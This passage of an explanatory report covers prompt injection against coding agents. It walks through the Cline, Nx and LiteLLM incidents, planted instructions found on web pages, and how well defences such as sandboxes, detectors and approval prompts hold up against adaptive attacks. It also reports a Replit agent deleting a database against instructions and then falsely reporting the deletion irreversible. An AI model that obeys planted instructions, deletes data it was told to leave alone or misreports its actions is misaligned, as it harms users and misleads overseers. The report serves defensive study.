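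Vendors and researchers also disagree about who should be told of a flaw. Anthropic published security advisories for the flaws that Check Point found. Lyons reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and GitHub had published no advisories for Guan's attacks and assigned no vulnerability identifiers, although Anthropic had rated the flaw in its own product 9.4 out of 10 for severity. GitHub called the exposure of credentials in Copilot a "previously identified architectural limitation".

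The vendors may have issued no advisories because an advisory normally lists the version that fixes a vulnerability, and no version fixes prompt injection. But companies use advisories to decide which software to update urgently. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version, so they don't receive later fixes automatically. Without an advisory, he said, they "may never know they are vulnerable".

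## Thefts and hidden instructions found in the wild

Criminals have also stolen credentials from the makers and users of coding agents. Reports of these thefts often merge three kinds of event, which differ in what the agent did. Suppose a thief obtains "maple-otter-42", the invented database password:

- **Injection.** The agent reads a planted bug report, follows the instructions in it and gives the password away.
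- **Malware that uses an agent.** A malicious program is already running on the developer's machine and tells an installed agent to search for passwords.
- **Ordinary credential theft.** A malicious program opens the configuration file itself.

A model that ignores planted instructions would prevent the injection. It might also refuse to search on the malware's behalf, but malware with the developer's privileges can read the file without the model's help. Ordinary credential theft would succeed even on a computer with no AI tools.

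### Cline: stolen before the flaw was public

The best-documented theft that probably began with a prompt injection involved Cline, an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers added a GitHub workflow in which Claude read each new issue and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it. The workflow had few permissions, but it shared a cache of build files with the nightly release workflow, which held the credentials for publishing new versions. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an attacker who controlled the agent could reach those credentials through the cache.

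The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, gives the finder's side of the story. (He is not the Khan whose session logs appear in *Soei*.) A further timeline, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, draws on GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. Together they give this order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the workflow |
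| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no answer |
| 28 January | An unknown user opens an issue containing injected text, then closes it and changes the title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in a way that suggests tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the workflow within about 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm token |
| 10 February | An anonymous email to Khan claims that stolen Cline credentials still work |
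| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing tokens |
| 17 February | Someone uses the surviving token to publish an altered package, which stays up for about eight hours |

Eight days after Khan publicly disclosed the flaw, an unknown attacker used a token that must have been stolen earlier, because Cline had already removed the vulnerable workflow. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the common version, in which the attacker exploited the flaw itself that day. The injected issue appeared 27 days after Khan's private report and 12 days before the public disclosure. The disclosure therefore probably didn't cause the theft, and Cline could have prevented the theft by acting on the report within four weeks.

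The evidence that the agent followed the instructions in the issue is strong but circumstantial. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious way in but says the attacker's first step is unclear. Neither he nor Cline has published a log of the agent following the planted text. The January issue was apparently not a test by Khan. In a statement collected by the AI Incident Database, he says he tried the attack only on a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions every time in that copy, though he doesn't say how many times he tried.

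The number of people affected is also uncertain. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a blog post that counted about 4,000 downloads, not machines. A developer who installs a package twice adds two downloads, and automated build systems can add many more. Cline does not say how many users were affected. Khan's warning about "millions of developers" was about a possible attack through Cline's editor extensions, which nobody altered.

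The altered package installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, without the user's consent. Apart from this addition and the version number, it matched the previous release. Cline calls the addition benign and says that nobody accessed user data. That description understates the risk of software that can control a computer, but the only theft that Cline or Khan reports is of Cline's own publishing credentials.

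### Nx: what the AI tools added

In August 2025, attackers stole a token for publishing Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, and released malicious versions on npm. The malware collected environment variables and tokens on each developer's machine, then published them in a new public repository on the developer's GitHub account. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to list files worth stealing.

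The malware already had the developer's privileges and gave the tools instructions directly, as a user would, with their permission checks turned off, so this was not an indirect prompt injection.

GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories. In its summary, the company calls them 1,079 "compromised developer systems", and Ganesan repeats the figure as a count of developer machines. But malware that ran twice could create two repositories, so the two counts can differ. In one part of the data analysed by the security company Wiz, 250 cases came from 225 users. The 1,079 repositories also cover only about 15 hours. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that secrets leaked from more than 1,700 users.

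The AI tools contributed little. GitGuardian found an AI tool on 33% of the affected systems, and Wiz found one on about half. The malware tried to use an AI tool on 366 systems, but only 95 (26%) produced the list of files. Wiz similarly found that the tools helped to take data in under a quarter of cases.

GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused. Wiz's breakdown gives refusals a smaller part:

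- Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini rejected fewer.
- Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches.
- Some tools had no credit left, or had faulty logins or settings.
- Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The attackers reworded the request during the campaign, and a version that presented it as authorised security testing led to more refusals.

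Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among more than 20,000 files taken this way. GitGuardian, with data on a similar number of victims, counted over 1,100 valid secrets in all. That would put the AI tools' share below about 9%, but the estimate is rough because the two companies collected and checked their data separately.

The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 such repositories, containing 82,901 secrets. Of these, 11,168 were valid, about ten times as many as in the first wave. Neither company describes any use of AI tools at this stage, so AI tools probably accounted for less than 1% of the whole loss.

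### Thefts that needed no agent

Ganesan lists Nx alongside Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in 2025 and 2026. The worm stole npm and GitHub tokens and used them to publish infected versions of packages its victims maintained. Ganesan doesn't mention an agent in the attack and blames long-lived publishing tokens that work from any machine. Shai-Hulud is relevant to people who run agents because agents often use the same kinds of token, but it is evidence about stolen tokens, not prompt injection.

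The LiteLLM compromise is harder to classify. LiteLLM connects software to many providers' language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The company FutureSearch first reported the problem to PyPI, and its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes code that stole credentials and spread to clusters of servers.

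Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives an AI agent a much larger part. According to this article, anyone who installed the update also received "an autonomous attack bot named hackerbot-claw". That bot did figure in the events that led to the theft, but OpenSourceMalware places it at the beginning:

1. On 27 February, hackerbot-claw attacked the project behind Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, and stole an access token.
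2. Aqua's replacement of its credentials was incomplete. On 19 March, attackers used surviving ones to compromise Trivy.
3. LiteLLM's build system ran the compromised scanner, which exposed LiteLLM's PyPI token.
4. On 24 March, attackers published the altered versions of LiteLLM.

An attacker therefore used the bot in an earlier break-in, and LiteLLM's users received a credential stealer. How independently the bot acted is also uncertain. Help Net Security says it needed no human direction after launch, whereas Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* accepts the link between Trivy and LiteLLM but says investigators have not reconstructed the exact build run.

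Sources also disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*. An alert from NHS Digital, part of England's health service, gives times almost three hours apart. Help Net Security's account matches the alert and reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that window. If downloads were steady, about 10,000 would fall within the first 40 minutes. Neither download figure is the number of victims, for the same reasons as in Cline's case.

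### Hidden text on ordinary web pages

Security companies have also searched for injected text before it causes a theft. They mostly looked at web pages, which a coding agent may read when it looks up documentation or an error message.

In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers first looked for typical phrases, then had the Gemini model judge the intent of the text, and finally checked the results by hand. They found:

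- pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone;
- guidance from website owners on how to summarise their pages;
- advertising that asked assistants to recommend a business;
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading;
- a small number of attempts to obtain data;
- several attempts to make an agent delete the user's files.

Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* describes a prompt injection that requested the machine's password file and login keys. Google thought its own example of attempted data theft was a website author's experiment. It considered the text telling agents to delete files unlikely to work, and did not report any agent following the instructions on any of the pages.

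Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 snapshot than in the November 2025 one, but it gave no totals. The increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

The other two searches used the companies' own monitoring data, and neither company says how many pages it checked. For Forcepoint, Mayur Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten live pages. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, sets out twelve cases. Sorted by what the text asked for, they look like this:

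| What the text sought | Forcepoint's 10 pages | Unit 42's 12 cases |
|---|---|---|
| A payment, donation or purchase | 2 | 4 |
| A secret or private data | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion of files or a database | 1 | 2 |
| A visit to an administrator's page | 1 | 0 |
| Promotion of a person, website or business | 2 | 3 |
| Nonsense, a refusal or other unwanted output | 3 | 2 |

These categories are based on what each page requested, and some of the authors may not have been serious. The Forcepoint page that asked for an API key also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the answer in a hacking contest, so it may have been a puzzle. Another page asked for a poem about corn. A third contained a comment labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover for an attack, although a joke seems at least as likely.

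Unit 42 also found a clearly deceptive page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount, which contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review in its headline, but says it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking system.

Sewani writes that in every Forcepoint case "a real-world action executes", but doesn't identify any agent that carried one out. So all three searches found that people plant such text, but none documented an agent obeying it.

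The searches could also miss the most dangerous text. The attacker who targeted Cline changed the title of the injected issue on the day it appeared, so a monthly archive could easily have missed the original title. Text written for one project's agent might not contain any of the stock phrases the companies looked for. Google's search also left out most social media.

### OWASP's wider record

OWASP, a software security non-profit, published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* in 2026. According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, while the new one lists known vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of risk. This is good evidence that agent security is a practical problem, but weaker evidence about which problem is most common.

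Of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents. Help Net Security gives this figure in support of its statement that coding agents drive most of the new attack data, but it counts products, not attacks. The article also lists the projects with the most security advisories:

| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

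An advisory records a flaw that someone found and the project disclosed. A careful company can therefore have more advisories than a careless one, and the vendors that published none for Guan's attacks have lower totals as a result. An advisory also doesn't mean that anyone used the flaw to steal something.

The article's headline attributes most agent security failures in production to prompt injection, but the text gives no count by cause. It says OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten risk categories, which is a judgement about where injection can play a part. Several of the article's main examples had other causes. A malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp had fifteen clean versions before its author added code to steal data. In 2025, with no attacker involved, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing, then falsely reported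 that the deletion could not be undone.

OWASP sensibly lists accidents and attacks together, since the permissions that let an agent delete a database by mistake would also let an attacker delete it through prompt injection. A company deciding what an agent may do should consider both. But readers who want to know how often attackers hijack agents have to count the attacks separately.

### Why the counts are too low and too high

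Many thefts never enter a public record. Wiz notified more than 50 organisations seriously affected by the Nx attack, and the vast majority had not known about it, even though their secrets had appeared on public GitHub pages. An injection in a company's private repository would leave no public trace, and the agent's commands might look like the developer's own. Cline's first audit found no unauthorised releases because the thief had not yet used the token. Victims who do notice a stolen key may have no duty to report it.

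Duplicates, however, inflate the totals. Forcepoint and Unit 42 both list the website perceptivepumpkin, which contains instructions for an agent to send $5,000, so adding their lists together would count it twice. One attack can also be counted as several. OpenSourceMalware divides the campaign that reached LiteLLM into seven phases, each of which could be a separate entry in a database. The AI Incident Database avoids some of this duplication by grouping articles about the same event, as it does for Cline.

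Loose labels can also inflate counts of attacks. OWASP says its 2026 list of the ten main risks for language models draws on thousands of real-world security incidents. The public index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has over 7,000 entries, but it seems to count much more than completed attacks as incidents, since it has a column for vulnerability identifiers and a severity level called "info". Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested in the text, so a hidden comment with instructions for an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent ever reads it.

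Automated searches also find many harmless pages. Google reports that most matches in a simple search were research papers, educational posts and security articles. Unit 42's article begins with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and a crude scanner could flag that note as an injection.

Removing the duplicates and false matches would still not give a rate of attacks per agent session, which requires two numbers from the same population:

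attack rate = sessions in which an agent met planted instructions / all sessions examined

The web searches count pages, regardless of how many agents read them. Incident databases count events that somebody noticed and reported, but not the sessions in which nothing happened. Model providers know how many requests they receive, but can't always tell whether an instruction in a file came from the project's owner or a stranger. The developer might know who wrote it, but often sees only part of what the agent read.

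A large set of session logs that includes tool results could supply both numbers, at least for the people and products it covers. The 635,886 sessions in *AgentLogs* are one candidate. Even a search that found no attacks would put an upper limit on their rate. If n independent sessions are equally likely to contain an attack and none does, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, or roughly one in 212,000 for 635,886 sessions. But sessions from the same repository are not independent, so the real limit would be higher, and it would cover only attacks the search could detect.

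## Tests of safeguards

Nobody can calculate how many thefts a safeguard would prevent in ordinary use, because the rate of real attacks is unknown. Experiments can show whether a safeguard stops particular attacks, how much useful work the agent still completes, and sometimes whether an attacker can adapt to the safeguard. Safeguards can act before a secret enters the context, before a tool call runs, before data leaves the machine, or after a leak.

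### Credential vaults

A credential vault acts at the earliest point, by keeping the secret where the agent can't read it. The vault that Kenney and colleagues describe works like this:

1. The customer sets up a connector, such as "GitHub", with a credential and the one address that may receive it.
2. The agent gets a list of connector names without the credentials.
3. The model writes a request that names a connector.
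4. A trusted component outside the agent's sandbox adds the credential, but only to requests for the approved address.
5. The service's answer goes back to the agent.

The researchers tested the vault on 27 September 2026 with two connectors and 16 probes in seven areas. They set the expected result of each probe in advance, and all 16 results matched. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it contained no credential. The researchers found no credential in the environment variables or file locations they checked, and none reached three services that repeat back whatever they receive.

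The other connector, for an economic data service, didn't work because the vault put the key in a part of the request where the service doesn't check for it. The service rejected the request, but nothing leaked. The researchers scored function separately from security, so this failure didn't affect the perfect security result.

Employees of the vault's maker ran the tests and chose the probes themselves. The vault passed all 16 probes, but even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. The tests did not cover redirected requests or a compromised destination.

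Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score is likelihood multiplied by impact, both rated from 1 to 5. The scores fell from 25 to 4 for pasting a secret into a prompt, but only from 25 to 12 for indirect prompt injection and from 20 to 15 for excess privilege. These are expert ratings, not measured risks, so the vault doesn't necessarily halve the number of successful injections. The researchers suggest running an injection benchmark to measure the remaining risk.

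### Why hide a credential that the agent can still use?

As in the first section's example, an attacker can get the agent to clear the test database without seeing the password. Hiding the password still helps, because the attacker can't steal it and use it later from another computer. Each misuse has to go through the agent while it is running.

Limiting the misuse itself requires other measures. If the connector's account is read-only, the database will reject any deletion the model attempts. If the agent sometimes has to delete test data, a program outside the model can check each request, allow small deletions and hold larger ones for a person to approve. A vault alone provides neither protection, which explains why the rating for excess privilege barely changed.

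An attacker who breaks into the vault can also copy the tokens it holds. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, a design published in November 2026, would replace those tokens with a separate key for each service, kept in secure hardware that doesn't release the keys. The harness, not the model, would supply the service's address. A person would sign a mandate listing the permitted services and actions, and would approve each risky action individually. Ganesan hasn't yet built a full implementation, so there are no test results. An injected instruction could still misuse any service that the mandate permits.

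### Rules about files

Developers without a vault can block the agent from opening certain files. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives an example that blocks environment variable files and a folder called "secrets". Claude Code combines these rules from the company, the user and the project, so a project's list doesn't replace the company's.

The rules leave gaps, however. Shobhan Roy of the University of Iowa wanted a compiler to read confidential research code without letting Claude Code read it. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), he listed 15 routes by which the code could reach the model and compared the permission rules with a sandbox that restricts the agent's shell commands.

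| Protection that covers the route | Routes |
|---|---|
| Both | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

Roy worked out most of this from documentation and saw only two routes blocked in practice, so the table describes coverage in one set-up, not how often attacks succeed. The more general, underlying problem is that the protections check the names of files and commands but can't detect which program is reading a file or why.

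The rules also took work to maintain. Roy's list grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. Over seven weeks, Claude Code refused 64 commands, and 54 of these were chained commands in which one forbidden part blocked the rest. None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files.

Exclusion settings don't always stop an agent from reading the listed files. Roy quotes GitHub's statement that Copilot's command-line tool and agent mode don't support content exclusion. Roy also quotes Cursor's warning that its ignore file can't stop the agent's terminal and MCP tools from reading the listed code. A developer who set up either one for an older feature may wrongly believe that the agent can't see those files.

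A written instruction is weaker still, because nothing enforces it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) was designed to compare a one-page rules file with an enforced gate in four coding agents. A script error applied the gate to most of the runs meant to test the file alone, so the study can't show how well the file works by itself. But agents tried to cross the gate in 5 of 90 steps, including two where they had the rules file.

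### Built-in settings and sandboxes

Many harnesses include enforced protections that users must switch on. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, Codex had the most developed sandbox in July 2026, Claude Code's was optional and OpenCode had none.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured what such settings achieve. (This is a different group from the one that wrote *Beyond the Payload*.) They planted malicious instructions and resources in 23 coding tasks and ran 2,500 trials with six agents, all using the model GLM-5.2. Where a harness allowed it, they compared results with a setting on and off:

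| Protection | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Work checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Review of permission requests | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
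| MCP permissions | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Injection filter (one agent) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

The protections can't be ranked from the table because each row comes from a test with different tasks and attacks. Network isolation disrupts some tasks more than others. Of the 162 work checks lost under isolation, 161 needed the network, so a developer whose task requires no downloads would lose very little.

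The averages hide large differences between products. Limits on file paths stopped every attack in Codex and gptme, an open-source agent, but almost none in Claude Code and Qwen Code. Agents completed less work in untrusted projects only because Gemini CLI refused to start.

Blocking listed commands seems to offer the best trade-off between security and usefulness. It even improved the agents' work, because some of the blocked attacks would have spoiled the results. But the test used the same attacks with the setting on and off, and an attacker who knew about the list could look for something it left out. Protection also depends on what the list contains. With gptme's built-in list active, 40% of the attack checks still succeeded.

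A strict sandbox reduces the number of tasks that coding agents complete and increases spending. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of model and agent on 89 tasks, with no attacks. They then repeated the tasks with limited network access, most files read-only and no administrator rights. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and spending rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven tasks were impossible under the restrictions, which could explain up to 7.9 points of each drop. The researchers did not tell the agents about the restrictions, and the extra failures were mostly timeouts and wrong solutions. An agent that knew the limits in advance might waste less effort on approaches the sandbox blocks.

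### Detectors and attackers who adapt

An injection detector checks a tool result before the model reads it. Developers can add one without changing the agent, but it has to recognise attacks among a lot of harmless text.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that prompt-injection detectors at their default settings raised false alarms on a fifth of harmless tool outputs. At TraceLab's average of 11 tool calls per user request, that would mean about two false alarms per request. When the detectors were adjusted to a 1% false-alarm rate, they missed almost every injected output. One of them, PIGuard, had caught nearly every injection in an older benchmark at the same false-alarm rate, so a good score on one test is weak evidence of how a detector will do on another.

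*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs and found that safety classifiers designed for chat worked poorly against instructions hidden in an agent's environment. Stronger written instructions to the model were the most effective single defence tested, but their effect on useful work varied between models.

A detector built for code may do better. *CodeSentinel* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 0.80 for its own detector and 0.70 for the next best. The F1 score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. Removing the suspicious text also harmed some clean code, lowering the model's score on one programming benchmark by 6.23 percentage points.

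Fixed attacks make all such defences look stronger than they are. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several on a small model. The highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% when the attacker could see the outcome and revise the attack text.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences, and another, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), that reported success rates above 90% against twelve. The attacks in the second study got past every detector tested, even when it was combined with others. The paper still describes detectors as useful against careless or opportunistic attackers. That is a reasonable case for adding a detector, but not for giving the agent more access because one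 is running.

### Limiting what an injection can do

Some designs restrict the agent's permissions, so they don't need to recognise malicious text. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which sets permissions before the agent has read anything a stranger could have written. A separate model sees only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness fixes these permissions and checks every tool call against them. When the main agent delegates part of the task, the subagent receives only the permissions for that part. A subagent that runs tests, for example, can't edit the source code.

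In a test with five Python repair tasks, the injected action ran in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 with three less restrictive arrangements. The agent completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the others. Five tasks are too few to show that this difference in completed repairs would stay as small in larger projects. An attacker could adapt by asking for something the agent is already allowed to do. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope doesn't keep data confidential and that permitted commands may run untrusted code, so it still needs a sandbox.

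CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes further and separates the model that plans from the text that might mislead it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains the steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. When the program has to interpret untrusted text, it calls a second model that has no tools.
3. The system stores the second model's answer with a record of where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the answer.
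4. Before each tool call, the system checks these records against its security policy.

An instruction in a bug report to email a password may fool the second model, but that model can't send email or add a step to the program. The report's text can still influence which planned steps run and what data they use.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in multi-agent systems. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successes all occurred when one agent passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as an instruction. A version of CaMeL that kept instructions and data separate between agents reduced the rate to 0.0%.

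Most of the improvement came from the older models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL reduced these two models' task success on a separate benchmark by an average of 13.4 percentage points, compared with 21.6 points across all five models. On these figures alone, that loss in task success looks hard to justify for the newest models. But the benchmark used fixed attacks, and CaMeL could be much more useful against attackers who adapt, because it protects the plan even if the model doesn't detect an attack.

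The tests didn't involve coding, where CaMeL may be harder to use. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any tool output, whereas a programmer often decides what to do next after reading an error message. Davidovich and colleagues also note that the original version used 2.8 times as many tokens.

### Asking a person to approve

Approval prompts leave the decision to the user, who may know that an action is wrong when no rule forbids it. They work only if the user reads and understands them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some cases involved both.)

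Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about office tasks such as email and purchasing:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
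| The user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information was clearly associated with better decisions. It is less certain that arranging the information by consequence helped further, because the interval for that difference includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

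Half the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than a developer would meet. If one in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did with the best prompt, they would refuse nearly 190 harmless requests for each unsafe one they stopped. At 33 seconds per decision, approving all 11 tool calls in an average request to the agent would take six minutes, so many developers would probably switch to automatic approval. Asking only about rare and serious actions, such as publishing code or deleting a database, would make better use of their attention.

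In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, a language model reviewed the requests instead of a person. None of the attack checks succeeded in Qwen Code, but 81.7% succeeded in Codex. Neither study shows how well an experienced developer would review requests during real work. Apiiro's scan showed that a saved approval can also leave a secret in a settings file.

### Before data leaves the machine

If a secret has entered a file or a tool result, a filter on the developer's machine can still remove it before the harness sends the request. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) evaluates eight techniques for this, and assumes that the developer's laptop can be trusted and that the model provider is curious but not malicious. A filter can't hide what the provider already knows from other sources. For example, removing a company's name from the prompt achieves little if the company pays the provider's bill.

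Simple filters search for known patterns. *SlotGuard* points out that these filters remove harmless text that resembles a secret and miss real secrets inside commands, web addresses and longer settings. Its method replaces each secret with a fake value of the same format and restores the real one locally when a command needs it, so the agent can use the secret without the provider receiving it.

Secret scanners have the same weakness, and their results depend on the surrounding text, so a single detection rate can be very misleading. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), TruffleHog found 67% of credentials when each was alone in a file, 83% in realistic settings files and 100% when a file contained several. It detected AWS credentials only when the matching secret key was also present, which is sensible because the key ID doesn't work without it.

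Output filters check what the model produces. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an attacker that kept revising its approach. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output filter written in ordinary code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

That result applies to a model's replies to a user, but a coding agent has many more ways to send data. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which proposes tighter confinement for coding agents, warns that pattern scanning catches only careless or word-for-word leaks. An agent allowed to read a secret and contact an outside service can send the secret in another form. The paper suggests either tracking sensitive data as it moves or never giving both permissions to the same part of the system. For instance, a developer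 could let one agent read the production settings but block its network access, and have a second agent look up documentation without access to those settings.

### Replacing a leaked key

Deleting the file that contains a leaked secret removes only one of the copies an agent session can leave behind. The owner can't search everywhere the others might be, and a thief may have one that nobody knows about. Replacing the secret disables every copy because the service stops accepting the old value.

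To replace a leaked secret, the owner should take these steps in order: create the new secret, give it to the programs that need it, cancel the old one, and check that the service now rejects the old one. Cline skipped that check or got it wrong. It deleted the wrong npm token, and someone used the surviving one eight days later. The owner should also keep the new secret out of the agent's context, or the next session could leak it in the same way.

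Cleaning up the copies is still worthwhile, since they may contain private code or other secrets. Developers can also keep secrets out of new logs. The system proposed in *Soei* filters each event before storing it, and its record contained no matches for credentials, whereas Khan's raw session logs had 1,326. However, the system omits prompts, commands and tool output altogether, which makes this result less impressive. It also leaves the original logs on disk, with the secrets still in them.

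Replacing a leaked secret doesn't undo anything a thief did while it still worked. The owner should check the service's access records for that period, especially for new accounts or keys, which could remain valid after the old secret is replaced.
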